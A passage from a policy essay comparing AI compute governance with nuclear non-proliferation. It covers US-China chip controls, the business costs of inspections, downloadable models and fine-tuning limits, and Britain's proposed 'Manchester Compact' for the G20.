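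Washington and Beijing are also far from accepting each other's AI programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left both superpowers with their arsenals, and by 1968 neither could expect to take away the other's. The United States, by contrast, is trying to limit China's access to the best chips through export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips could make up about a third of China's compute. American officials who investigate data centres in Malaysia may therefore be more worried about China than about Malaysia.

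Beijing has applied pressure of its own, including strict export controls, announced in autumn 2025, on the rare earths that chip makers need. It has also been wary of buying from Nvidia. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. In July 2026 Trump said America's goal must be to "dominate the future".

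The official AI talks are a small sign that the United States and China accept each other's AI development, since a channel for reporting incidents is useful only if both countries keep building AI. The superpowers were still racing to build missiles when they wrote the NPT, so competition does not rule out an agreement about third countries. But Beijing would have good reason to ask whether inspections of chips in Malaysia were really aimed at slowing China's own AI programme, a concern Moscow did not have about American inspections in Sweden.

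### Private companies and ordinary business

Governments ran the Cold War bomb programmes, although private firms supplied many of the parts. In the United States, competing companies build frontier AI. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to find out how worried he should be. A joint policy would have to bind such companies as well as their governments, and the companies could lose a great deal of business.

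Much more money is at stake than in the nuclear trade of the 1970s. America's biggest technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, or 2 per cent of the country's economic output. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million. If inspectors delayed the site in the worked example by a year, the cost could be similar, whereas South Africa lost relatively little when it abandoned two test shafts in the desert.

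Most of that value is civilian. Sullivan argues that inspectors can draw a fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, while the same AI model can help with both medical research and an attack. The nuclear line was less clear than he suggests, since India used plutonium from a research reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Still, a country could generate nuclear electricity without separating plutonium. A country that gave up the ability to train advanced AI models might have to rely on foreign ones for its hospitals, its industry and perhaps its army.

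Companies could also help with enforcement. A cloud company knows who rents its chips and can close an account in minutes, and a chip maker with few customers can monitor its large orders. But both powers would have to trust the companies' reports. China may doubt that American cloud companies would report on American allies, and the United States may doubt that Chinese companies would report on China's partners.

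### Models that anyone can download

A state can start from an existing model, because developers publish the weights of many models. Two of these already exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for new models. DeepSeek-R1, from China, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither government can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

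Nuclear technology leaked too. The Soviet Union gave China drawings and equipment, and A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European company to Pakistan. But both countries still needed years to produce the material for a bomb. A downloaded model is already finished, and the only hardware needed is enough chips to run it, far fewer than its developers used to train it.

Changing such a model is cheaper than training one. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. The 16 H100s that they would allow outside monitored sites would take about two years to pass the main limit, but could exceed this lower one in about ten weeks:

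10²³ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 72 days

Better methods also let small models match larger ones on some tests. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a downloadable model, achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers did this by choosing and cleaning their training data more carefully. Counting chips therefore becomes a weaker check as methods improve, although similar results on some benchmarks do not make the two models equal.

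A late starter would find it hard to reach the frontier with downloaded models alone, because developers can keep their best models private. Downloadable models are most dangerous if an older one is already good enough for an attack. American and Chinese companies publish many of the leading downloadable models, so the two governments would have to restrict their own developers before they could deny such models to others. Each might hesitate, because its companies can win users abroad by releasing free models. If only one government restricted releases, the other's companies could supply the same countries.

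### Third states and the Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement that would cover the leading developers themselves. On 30 November 2026 Burnham said that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

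- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and "bad actors" cannot get hold of it.

Only the last part resembles non-proliferation. The other three would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies, because they build most of the leading models. Sweden and India similarly asked in the 1960s for nuclear safeguards to cover the superpowers too. They failed, and Britain may have the same trouble with Trump, who opposes global rules on AI.

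Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Beijing might find tests by a third country easier to accept than American ones, though Britain is a close American ally.

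The British government presents itself as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). It plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). That could weaken its case, because other governments may ask why they should accept rules that Britain has not yet imposed at home.

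Burnham's announcement includes no penalties and no plan to stop a country that refuses to take part. The G20 includes the United States, China and five of the six countries in the table of planned data centres, but not the UAE. Greminger supports a separate proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks, with shared definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. The compact would be closer to joint enforcement if governments could agree on how to respond.

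Other third states may prefer to make themselves harder to police. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a country or bloc with a single-digit share of the world's compute could gain influence by threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters can. Europe 2031 argues for building more data centres in Europe so that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off its access to AI. An agreement between the United States and China to control everyone else's chips would strengthen the case for seeking such leverage, much as fear of abandonment once led South Korea to seek a nuclear bomb.
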